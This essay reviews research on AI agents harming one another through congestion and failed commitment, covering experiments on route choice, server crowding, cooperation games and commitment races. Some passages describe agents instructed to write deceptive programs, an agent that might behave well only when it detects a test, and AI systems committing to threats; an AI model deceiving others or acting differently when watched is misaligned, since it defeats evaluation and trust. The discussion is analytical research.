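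A program that finds such a site down loses because other programs share its ability, just as the drivers on the bridge shared theirs. The site's owner also loses but never had that ability, so the owner's loss is an ordinary externality. Willis and colleagues do not compare either loss with the harm from lost commitment.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents pursuing their own goals can settle into a pattern that is bad for the whole system. One of the 15 risks they test is "competitive resource overreach," in which agents congest a shared resource.

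The premise should be that resources are close to full, not just limited, because general use of a new option makes everyone worse off only in that case. When there were only ten drivers, the bridge helped everyone.

The premise about timing is stronger than the argument needs. If the 18 drivers gained access to the bridge one at a time, they would still all end up crossing it and paying 360, because the outcome depends on how many eventually have access. If only ten could ever cross, those ten would pay 280 each and the other eight 350, for an average of 311. Timing still matters because when a capability spreads slowly, people can see costs rising and add capacity or agree on rules before the damage is complete. They have no such warning if everyone gets it on the same day.

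One game that Willis and colleagues use makes the premise about size more precise. Each player has one unit, which she can keep or contribute. The contributions double, and all the players share the result equally. In a group of four, contributing a unit gives each player 0.5, so the contributor loses 0.5 and the other three gain 1.5 between them. In a group of 64, it gives each player only about 0.03, so the contributor loses 0.97 and the other 63 gain 1.97 between them. Each player in the larger group has a stronger reason to keep her unit and little reason to care what any one other player does, but keeping the unit does no less total harm.

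### Eighteen language models and a bridge

A test of the argument should give agents an extra option and hold everything else fixed. Goodyear and colleagues did this with the 18-driver game. In some runs, 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played 40 rounds without the bridge. In other runs, 18 copies played 40 rounds with it. The instructions gave the cost of every road and told each agent to maximize its own payoff.

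A language model has no record of earlier rounds unless it is given a written account. Goodyear and colleagues varied this account in three ways. It was either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a short summary. It included either the agent's past payoffs or its regrets, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route. It also covered either everyone's past routes or only the agent's own. The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the bridge on average in each of the eight combinations.

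| | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs, everyone's routes** | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| **Payoffs, own routes only** | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| **Regrets, everyone's routes** | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| **Regrets, own routes only** | 17.52 | 17.71 |

In equilibrium all 18 agents would take the bridge, and an average of 14.82 students took it when they played the same game. Whatever else the account contained, more agents took the bridge when it gave them a summary instead of a transcript, regrets instead of payoffs, or only their own routes instead of everyone's. In the combination closest to equilibrium, averages of 0.11 and 0.17 agents took the two old routes, which implies a cost of about 357 per agent, compared with 360 in equilibrium.

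Regrets probably helped because an agent that takes the bridge always has a regret of zero. Seeing everyone's routes seems to have led some agents to second-guess the others. Goodyear and colleagues describe a sample of reasoning in which an agent worried that the bridge would become congested if everyone thought as it did. This was a mistake because crossing is always cheaper, but it would save the other agents money if it kept an agent off the bridge.

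Without the bridge, the number of agents on each route swung widely from round to round, although in most of the combinations it averaged close to nine, as it would in equilibrium. When agents had full transcripts, only about 15 percent of them were on the less crowded route in a typical round. This implies that their average cost was at least 340, far above 300, even without the bridge. With summaries, about 40 percent were on the less crowded route, which implies a cost only slightly above 300.

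Agents with summaries generally earned less than agents with transcripts when the bridge was open, and much more when it was not. The bridge therefore did the most harm to agents that had played the original game well. This suggests that agents become more exposed to this kind of harm as they get better at pursuing their own payoffs, which supports the argument.

The evidence comes from only one model on one network, and it doesn't show that AI agents are more exposed than people. Agents and students both pay 360 if everyone crosses, and in half of the combinations fewer agents than students crossed.

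### When agents crowd together by mistake

Groups of similar agents can also do badly because they all make the same mistake. We can distinguish this from harm caused by externalities by asking whether an agent would gain by changing only its own choice. A driver who gives up the bridge while everyone else crosses pays 30 more. But if 15 of 18 drivers crowd onto one of the two old routes before the bridge opens, they have failed to coordinate, because each pays 360 and any one of them could pay 250 by switching.

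Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report an extreme case in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. Before each round, a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round. With only this message, the average trip took 64 minutes.

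The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch to the recommended road. The average travel time rose to 95 minutes. About 96 percent of the agents used the same road, and most of them kept choosing it, apparently because they expected the others to leave. Any one agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The researchers continued all ten runs to round 100, and the agents were still crowded onto one road in every run.

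This experiment changed what the agents knew, not which options they had. The agents were still better off with two roads than with one. With only one road, every trip would have taken 100 minutes. The second road could have saved each agent 40 minutes, but after the warning it saved only 5. The agents wasted most of the benefit of the second road, whereas the 18 drivers would be better off without their extra option.

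The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, the average trip after the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, so more reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem.

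People did much better, averaging about 62 minutes per trip in groups of 20 with the warning. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80.

The experiment also partly supports the premise about timing. In some runs, the researchers replaced a plain traffic report with the tip and the warning after 30 rounds. In the next round, no agent chose the road that had been less crowded. Agents that run on the same model can evidently all change their behavior at once. The researchers changed only a message, but a capability added by a model update might spread just as quickly.

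### Spare capacity that agents leave unused

The same three researchers found similar waste on computer servers. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had an unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so eight of the nine jobs could succeed. Server A had recently been down, but the agents saw a record of a successful request, which showed that it was working again.

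With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, and about six jobs succeeded. When the other eight agents all choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success at A but is certain to succeed at B, so this was also a failure to coordinate. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and completed an average of only 4.88 jobs.

If A had been the only server and all nine agents had used it, six jobs would have succeeded. The option to use B was therefore almost worthless for the first four models. It was harmful for Gemini, whose agents completed about one job fewer than they could have without B. The extra option hurt these agents only because they used it badly. Well-coordinated agents would have completed eight jobs with the same two servers.

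Giving each agent its own random number, with no instruction about how to use it, raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, the averages were 5.12 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.50 with Gemini. Different numbers let identical agents make different choices. Different numbers would not help the 18 drivers, because each driver would want to cross the bridge whatever her number was.

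Better information about an option can make the result worse. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced A's capacity from six to three, at most five jobs could succeed. Showing GPT-6 Luna agents the record of A's recovery raised the share choosing A from 36 to 91 percent, and the average number of completed jobs fell from 4.71 to 3.75.

The agents could all crowd into A without losing any work when only six jobs remained or when they had two more rounds instead of one.

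### Whether more sophisticated agents do worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource or hold back. The resource could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents ran on very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each agent's model forecast demand from how many agents had recently tried to use the resource.

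Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At the lowest, the agents flipped weighted coins. Higher levels added different models, learning from experience, and a tendency to form groups. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the coin flippers overloaded it least. When it could serve more, the most sophisticated populations did best. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

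The gap is large when the resource is very scarce. With a capacity of one, the agents at the highest level overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, whereas independent coin flips would overload it in about 26 percent.

But the coin flippers had an advantage, because Johnson set their chance of using the resource to its capacity divided by the number of agents, so that average demand matched capacity. The other agents knew neither number. The comparison is therefore partly between agents with a good rationing rule and agents without one.

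Johnson's scoring also makes it hard to say that the agents harmed one another. When the resource is not overloaded, an agent that uses it gains a point and an agent that holds back loses one. When it is overloaded, the scores reverse. With a capacity of one, if a single agent uses the resource, the seven agents score −5 in total. If two agents use it, the resource is overloaded, but the total rises to 3 because the five that held back each gain a point. Agents that tended to follow their models' forecasts could therefore win 84 percent of the time in a system that was nearly always overloaded, mostly by holding back.

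An overload could still be disastrous for the people who depend on the resource. In one of Johnson's examples, hospital monitors and pumps share a wireless channel, and an overload could delay an alert. But every agent in the study always had the same two options, so the study can't show what happens when agents gain a new one.

### What happens in larger groups

If the argument is right, results should get worse as groups grow. Willis and colleagues tested this with three games. The first is the game in which contributions double. In the second, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that can run out if they take too much.

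The researchers asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for each game and turn them into code. They requested selfish strategies in some instructions and strategies that would benefit the group in others. They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy users with higher payoffs. The table gives the groups' eventual total payoff on a scale from 0, the worst possible, to 100, the best possible.

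| | Contributions that double | Avoiding a disaster | Shared harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4** | 65 | 57 | 91 |
| **Groups of 64** | 4 | 23 | 15 |

In groups of 64, most users ended up with selfish strategies in all three games. Groups of four did better partly because some happened to contain only cooperative strategies. These groups earned a lot, so other users copied their strategies. A group of 64 is very unlikely to contain only cooperative strategies by chance.

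This is the best evidence that the number of agents matters, although the experiments varied only the size of the group, not its options. In the game where contributions double, each player would get 2 per round if players could only contribute, and gets 1 if everyone keeps their unit. The option to keep the unit therefore lowers each player's equilibrium payoff by 1. This loss is the same whether the group has four members or 64, but agents in larger groups are more likely to actually suffer it.

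The result also depends on the simulated users, who care only about payoffs and copy one another freely. Outcomes differ by model too. In the same game, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, while groups using only GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result.

Language models don't always use an option that would benefit them. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone may lose whatever they have left. Most of the models contributed about 20 units, their fair share, regardless of how likely the loss was. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk and contributing only reduced what they kept.

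This cooperation partly reflects the agents' instructions, so it may not mean that AI agents are too cooperative for the argument to apply to them. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing in the game without risk. Agents that work for paying clients may well receive similar instructions.

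In the same study, one agent sometimes had a large effect on the group. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, usually with nothing to spare. When Qwen3-235B took the place of one copy, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round. If the chance of losing everything is 90 percent and a player withholds the last 2 units that the group needs, the other five players lose 18 each on average. The player who withheld them also loses almost 18, so withholding them is a mistake as well as an externality.

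Larger populations did not always favor selfish models. When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copied more successful models, a population of six favored Qwen, which contributed the least. At moderate and high risk, a population of 30 favored Gemini, which contributed its fair share. The agents still played in groups of six, drawn from a larger population, so this doesn't contradict the results of Willis and colleagues.

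### If a few companies control most of the agents

One objection is that a few companies may end up running most AI agents. A company that controls many agents has a reason to care about the harm they do to one another.

The road network shows how much this could help. If two companies each control nine of the 18 drivers and try to minimize their own drivers' total cost, then in equilibrium each sends five drivers over the bridge and two along each old route. The average cost is 311, much closer to the original 300 than to 360.

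The benefit disappears quickly as the number of companies grows. With six companies that control three drivers each, all 18 drivers cross the bridge and the total is 360 again. Each company considers the harm to its own three drivers, but this is too small a part of the total harm to change its decision.

If one company controls nine drivers and the other nine choose for themselves, the company sends only three of its drivers over the bridge. Its average cost is 340, compared with 300 for the independent drivers, who all cross. Keeping six drivers off the bridge helps the independent drivers three times as much as it helps the company.

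A company that supplies the model agents run on does not necessarily control the agents. In the experiment with the warning, all 50 agents ran on one model, but each tried to shorten only its own trip. A supplier's large market share reduces the externality only if the supplier can make its customers' agents hold back, or if the agents can easily contract with one another.

Large operators also weaken the argument because others have a reason to respond to them. A rival will hardly notice one small agent's new capability, but it will notice if a company with half the market gains it, just as the exporting firm's only rival noticed the firm's new market. Having fewer and larger operators therefore reduces the harm from externalities and leaves more room for harm from lost commitment.

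### If agents have to pay for what they use

Another objection is that the owner of a crowded resource can charge for it. A toll would work on the road network. Suppose the toll for crossing the bridge is 110 and all 18 drivers share the revenue equally. Two drivers cross and eight take each old route. Each driver pays just under 298 after receiving a share of the revenue, which is the same as the average with free bargaining.

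The price works because each driver pays for roughly the harm she does to the others. So this objection accepts the argument's account of how the harm arises, but suggests that the harm may be easy to prevent. How easy depends on whether someone can set and collect a price. Companies that sell computing power already charge for it, but the small websites that went down had apparently not been able to charge or restrain the programs that overloaded them.

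A badly designed price can create a new problem. Huang and colleagues studied agents competing for cheap computing time, where an agent could pay a fee to secure its place in the queue. They found that some agents could repeatedly take the cheap time and leave others waiting. Warning agents to behave fairly often did not stop this.

Paying for priority differs from paying for use. Suppose two agents want the same slot, which is worth 4, and normally each has an equal chance of getting it, so each expects 2. If only one can pay 1 to go first, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both can pay, both do, and their chances are equal again but each has paid 1. The fee doesn't reduce demand for the slot, so the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma over who goes first.

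An owner who can't charge agents may block them instead. For example, a website owner who expects automated visitors to overload the site, and can't tell the careful ones from the rest, may turn them all away. The careful agents then lose access because of what the owner thinks they might do. This harm comes from lost commitment, since the owner can respond to the agents as a group even though each is too small for anyone to respond to individually.

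## The case that lost commitment matters more among AI agents

A careful agent that can't prove it is careful has the same problem as the trustee: others turn it away because of what it might do. The argument that lost commitment does more harm than externalities among AI agents has four premises: the largest stakes are in dealings between a few capable agents, these agents foresee one another's options well, contracts that are easy to make remove many externalities, and the remaining problem is whether others believe an agent's promises and threats.

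### A few agents with a lot at stake

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asks why very capable AI systems would fight if some settlement would leave all of them better off. The essay is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* Artificial general intelligences (AGIs) are systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Clifton's main answers are that the systems may hide information about their strength or resolve, be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, or fail to coordinate on one.

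One of Clifton's examples is a holy site that two countries both want and can't divide. Suppose the site is worth 100 to each country, each has an equal chance of winning a war over it, and a war does 20 worth of damage to each. Tossing a coin for the site would give each country 50 on average, while a war would give each only 30. But the country that loses the toss gets nothing if it accepts the result and can expect 30 if it fights. It will therefore fight unless both countries have bound themselves beforehand to accept the result.

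This supports the premise that a few powerful agents can lose a lot because they can't make binding promises. But Clifton's category of commitment problems is broader than lost commitment. It includes the prisoner's dilemma, where the harm comes from the other player's use of the option to defect. Similarly, two countries that can build a new weapon equally fast have a lot at stake, but their loss is an externality. When there are few agents, each has reason to respond to what the others can do, but that response may not cause most of the harm.

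Clifton also doesn't estimate how much agents would lose through each mechanism. A thousand small losses on crowded servers may together exceed one large loss from a failed negotiation.

### How well agents foresee one another's options

Lost commitment doesn't require good foresight, since suspicion alone can make an investor decline.

Better foresight can even reduce the harm. Suppose 30 percent of trustees would share although they could keep everything. That is less than a third, so an investor that can't tell the trustees apart declines, and every trustee gets 1. If the investor could also tell which trustees would share, it would invest in those, and they would get 3. So the harm depends on whether agents can foresee only what others are able to do or also what they will do.

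*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. The models read 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the comments were removed and the strategy names disguised, and 84 percent when nearly every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Mistral Small, a weaker model, was right 40 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 80 percent when it reasoned first.

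In the example, 88 percent accuracy would be enough to support trust. Suppose the investor reads both kinds of trustee with that accuracy. A favorable reading raises the chance that a trustee will share from 30 to 76 percent, so the investor invests after a favorable reading and declines after an unfavorable one. A trustee that shares then gets 3 in 88 percent of deals and 1 in the rest, an average of 2.76. A trustee that keeps everything gets 5 in 12 percent of deals and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.48. If investors act on their readings, sharing earns more on average than keeping everything whenever the readings are right more than two thirds of the time.

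Real agents may be harder to read than the programs in the test, which nobody wrote to fool a language model. An agent that makes its decisions inside a neural network has no short program to inspect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other in the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds and could read their opponent's previous program before each rewrite. Some had instructions to deceive their opponents where this would help. Only these agents often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead, and they did not do much better than their opponents.

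Deception didn't always disappear, though. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread, the population in the prisoner's dilemma could settle stably on either honest cooperators or deceivers. In the coin game, agents with no instructions about honesty took over. Over the ten rounds, the programs examined each other's code less, and the agents relied more on their opponents' past behavior.

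Even perfectly readable code doesn't guarantee trust. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that every equilibrium without randomized choices in the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs instead. For example, two programs that always defect can still be in equilibrium when each can read the other's code.

### Whether cheap contracts leave only the problem of trust

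Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of finding trading partners, negotiating with them, writing contracts and checking compliance. They also expect agents to make it cheaper to enforce commitments and verify identities. If so, people could settle many disputes over externalities that now cost too much to negotiate.

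But Shahidi and colleagues don't expect this to solve every problem. They warn of congestion, and of cases where every user has good reason to adopt an agent but the overall result is poor because the agents harm one another. Easy negotiation also wouldn't stop any of the 18 drivers from holding out for a larger payment.

Contracts also prevent lost commitment, which is a more serious difficulty for the argument. If someone will enforce a driver's promise to stay off the bridge, someone can probably enforce the trustee's promise to share, which needs only one signature. If nobody will enforce promises, contracts can't solve either problem. The premise helps the argument only if agreements over shared resources are easier to enforce than agreements in the highest-stakes deals.

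That may well be true in some areas. A server can automatically refuse requests above an agreed limit, but no court can make the AI agents of two rival governments keep a promise. Most business between AI agents will fall between these two cases.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how language models behave when enforcement is certain. The six agents included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Each was instructed to maximize its own points in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player game about contributing to a common pool. The researchers tested almost every combination of agents three times.

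In one version, each agent proposed a contract setting payments between players based on their actions. The agents voted on the proposals and then played under the winning contract. In another version, they voted on a mediator, a third party that would choose for any agent that delegated its decision. The mediator's plan was public and could depend on how many agents delegated. Two other versions tested repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners whose past actions the agents could see.

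The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users switched to the more successful agents.

| | All agents equally common | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| **No addition to the game** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Same partner repeatedly** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Changing partners, with their records** | 0.32 | – |
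| **Changing partners, with longer records** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without help, all the agents except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts recovered about 80 percent of what the agents were losing. This is good evidence that language models can use binding agreements that serve their interests. But these averages combine games where the loss is an externality with a trust game where it comes from lost commitment, so they don't show that either kind of loss is harder to prevent.

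Contracts didn't divide the gains evenly. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. An agent that can bind itself may therefore still get a bad deal.

### What makes an AI agent's commitment believable

In the experiment, the rules of the game guaranteed that every contract would hold. Elsewhere, an agent has to convince others that it will keep its word. AI agents have some ways of doing this that people lack.

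Readable code is evidence of what an agent will do only if the agent runs that code. Special hardware or cryptographic proofs could certify which program produced an output. But a certified program doesn't bind its owner, who may have another program with access to the same bank account. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. It avoids this problem for payments because it can hold the money itself and pay it out by rules that its creator can no longer change. But it can't stop an agent from revealing a secret or breaking into a computer.

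An investor could also test a copy of the trustee's agent. If the agent keeps the money at least two thirds of the time, the chance that it shares in all three of three independent tests is at most one in 27, or about 4 percent. Sharing in all three would be fairly convincing evidence, but only if the copy couldn't tell a test from a real deal. If it could, it might share in every test and then keep the money in the real deal.

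Clifton suggests that agents could let copies of themselves inspect each other and send back only the information needed for an agreement. This would help an agent that can't easily prove its honesty without also revealing a weakness. Unlike human inspectors, who can't forget on request, the copies could then be deleted, and if both sides could verify the deletion, anything else the copies had learned would stay secret.

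Agents might even build a successor together and give it the goal of carrying out their treaty. Clifton points out that this could take time, and that an agent working to make itself easier to trust may fall behind a rival. Agents could also become able to start a destructive conflict before they are able to build such a successor. For some very complex systems, the only way to predict their behavior might be to run simulations that take a lot of computation.

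Reputation is less reliable if agents can change their names. In the repeated trust game, a trustee that keeps the money gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. If it can return under a new name that investors trust just as much, it loses nothing. Investors who realize this will distrust newcomers, including honest ones. A newcomer could put down a deposit of more than 2 that it forfeits if it keeps an investor's money, but this again requires someone to enforce the arrangement.

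Copies of an agent can make a reputation stronger if they share a name. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a trustee's agent, and investors will stop trusting all of them if one keeps the money. The company gains 2 from that one deal but loses 2,000 in the next round of deals, so it has a good reason to make every copy share the money. A shared name protects investors much less if each copy works for a different client and no client cares what happens to the others.

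The results of Tewolde and colleagues suggest that current models don't use reputations very well. Their agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Giving the agents more information, including the records of a partner's earlier partners, made the average result worse.

### The developer's option to step in

An agent's promise may be worth little if its developer can retrain or override it. Suppose the trustee is an AI agent that will certainly share. Its developer receives whatever it earns and can override it to take everything after the investor has paid. This puts the developer in the human trustee's position, so the investor declines and the developer gets 1 instead of 3.

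The developer could visibly give up its power to override the agent, but then it couldn't stop the agent from committing to something by mistake. Suppose the developer earns 3 from a normal deal and loses 97 from a mistaken one. If 2 percent of deals are mistaken, its average payoff is 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 97 = 1, the same as it gets by keeping the override and losing the investor's trust. If mistakes are more common than that, the developer does better to keep the override.

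A narrower override avoids most of this trade-off. Suppose the developer can cancel a deal but can't take the money, and canceling leaves both sides with 1. The investor then gets at least 1, so it is willing to invest. The developer gets 3 from a normal deal, so it has no reason to cancel one. If 2 percent of deals involve a mistake, and the developer catches and cancels all of them, its average payoff is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.96.

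This works only if the investor can verify that the developer has no other way to interfere. The developer also has to notice the mistake in time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both crew members. The operators had about a minute to override the system but trusted it.

Even a narrow override makes threats less believable. In Chicken, an agent that throws out its steering wheel has not committed itself if its developer can still apply the brakes. If the other driver expects the developer to brake, she goes straight, and the developer gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4. But the brakes also prevent a crash if both drivers have thrown out their wheels.

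### When believable commitments do harm

Anything that makes promises more believable can also help people who make threats. Suppose an attacker encrypts files worth 10 to their owner and demands 6 to restore them. The owner pays only if she thinks the chance of getting the files back is more than 60 percent. An attacker that can prove its program will release the files on payment will therefore collect more ransoms. In this case, the owner is better off if the attacker can't commit.

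Clifton makes a similar point about conflict between AI systems. Perfect commitment and disclosure might prevent some kinds of conflict, but a small improvement in these abilities could increase the losses by encouraging agents to commit to more threats, some of which they would carry out.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on what others have committed to. In their simplest example, one player can keep a coin or hand it over. The second player can then start a nuclear war that would be infinitely bad for both. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out a threat to start the war. If the second player can bind itself beforehand to start the war unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

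Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if such commitments leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players make them in. Neither the coin game nor the trust game is resilient, but commitment helps in the trust game, because a trustee that can bind itself to share raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. So commitments may do good or harm in a game that is not resilient.

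Their main example involves escrow, an arrangement that holds a buyer's payment until the sale is complete. Suppose a buyer values a digital file at 30, the price is 10, and each side deposits 15. The seller publishes a digital fingerprint that lets the escrow program check whether a file is the right one. If the buyer accepts the delivery, the seller receives the price and both get their deposits back. If she disputes it, the program checks the file. If the file is right, she loses her deposit. If it is wrong, the seller loses its deposit and she gets all her money back. Normally the seller sends the right file, the buyer accepts it, and she gains 20.

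But suppose the seller can first commit to sending the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right file. If she refuses, she gets the wrong file, disputes it and ends up with 0. If she obeys, she gets the right file but loses her deposit, which leaves her with 30 − 10 − 15 = 5, so she obeys. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the attack depends on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that a seller will harm the buyer if doing so costs nothing.

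The attack also depends on the buyer's ability to commit. If she couldn't bind herself, she would accept the right file once she had it, whatever she had promised. The seller would know this, so the demand would be pointless. Her option to make a binding commitment therefore causes commitment-driven harm. It lowers her payoff from 20 to 5, and she would gain by visibly giving it up.

The second escrow program that Landis and Schwartzbach examine is resilient because it sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. If the seller forced the buyer to make a false complaint, the judge might believe her and the seller could lose money, so the seller has no reason to force one.

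They also prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can make these commitments stays resilient when fewer can. The designer of a market for AI agents can therefore focus on the case in which every agent can commit. A computer can efficiently check whether a game is resilient if it has two players who can see all earlier moves, but the problem is hard in general.

### Racing to commit first

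Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how the power to commit could lead to disaster between a few very capable agents. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its choices will usually give way to a commitment it knows about, so each agent wants the others to learn of its commitment before they make their own. All of them therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully, although they would all be better off if everyone took more time.

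It matters which agent learns of the other's commitment, not which agent acts first. Two agents that have never met can therefore make commitments that later prove incompatible. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have different standards for which demands are fair.

Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 hours of computing time and get nothing if they can't agree. The first can use only 50 hours, while the second can use all 100. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains and gives each system 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the first system gets 33⅓ hours and the second gets 66⅔. Now suppose the first has committed to refusing anything less than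 50 hours and the second to refusing anything less than 66⅔. Each demand is fair under one of these rules, but together they add up to 116⅔ hours, so both systems get nothing.

Clifton points out that making commitments more believable doesn't solve this problem, because agents may still have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Clifton suggests adding a promise to try to settle the matter by another procedure if the commitments clash. For example, each agent could reduce its demand by half of the excess. The first system would then get 41⅔ hours and the second 58⅓. But each could get 5 more hours by raising its original demand by 10, so this procedure encourages larger demands.

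*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a more optimistic view in April 2025. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The piece now begins with a warning that its argument may have a fatal flaw, but it still suggests that its solution might stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they may be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a lasting commitment simply by changing its own code, and that some systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely it is. Kokotajlo says he is not certain it is a big problem.

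Commitment races also support the argument less directly than they seem to. When both drivers in Chicken can throw out their steering wheels, their loss is an externality, even though the extra option is the power to commit. The same is true in the coin game, where one player loses because the other can make a believable threat. Much of the danger in dealings between a few powerful agents comes from commitments that others can make, rather than from an agent's inability to make its own.

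### An experiment with one extra option

Neither Tewolde and colleagues nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave one agent an extra option and measured how another agent responded. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues used, the trustee always had the option to keep the money. If the trustee could only share, the investor would get 10 by investing and 6 by declining, so it would invest and each would get 10. With the option to keep the money, each gets 4 in equilibrium.

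The newer models played close to this equilibrium. The investors may have declined because they foresaw what the trustees would do, but these models defected in all four games, so the investors might have declined anyway. We can't tell which without a version in which the trustee can only share.

Researchers could answer this with the trust game with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, assigning pairs of agents at random to the four versions in the table. The harmless option is to waste the money, which would give the trustee 2 and the investor 0. The trustee has no reason to do this because it gets 3 by sharing.

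| | Trustee's options | Options the investor knows about | Trustee's predicted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra option** | Share | Share | 3 |
| **Secret option** | Share or keep | Share | 5 |
| **Known option** | Share or keep | Share or keep | 1 |
| **Harmless option** | Share or waste | Share or waste | 3 |

The private gain is the trustee's average payoff with the secret option minus its average payoff without the option, and the commitment effect is the change in that payoff when the secret option becomes known. Suppose investors invest 90 percent of the time when they think the trustee can only share and 20 percent when they know that it can keep the money. If trustees always keep the money when they can, they average 2.8 without the option, 4.6 with the secret option and 1.8 with the known one. The private gain is 1.8 and the commitment effect is −2.8, so having the known option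 lowers the trustee's average payoff by 1.

The harmless option tests the investor's reasoning. If investors decline just as often when the trustee can waste the money, they are probably reacting to the possibility of a bad result rather than to the trustee's incentives.

The same agents could also play the prisoner's dilemma, with neither, one or both players able to defect. The predicted payoffs for the player who gets the option first are again 3, 5 and 1, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of harm directly. They could also replace the trustee's option with a developer's power to override the trustee. In one version the developer could take the money, and in another it could only cancel the deal and return both sides to 1. If investors understand the difference, they should decline in the first version and invest in the second.
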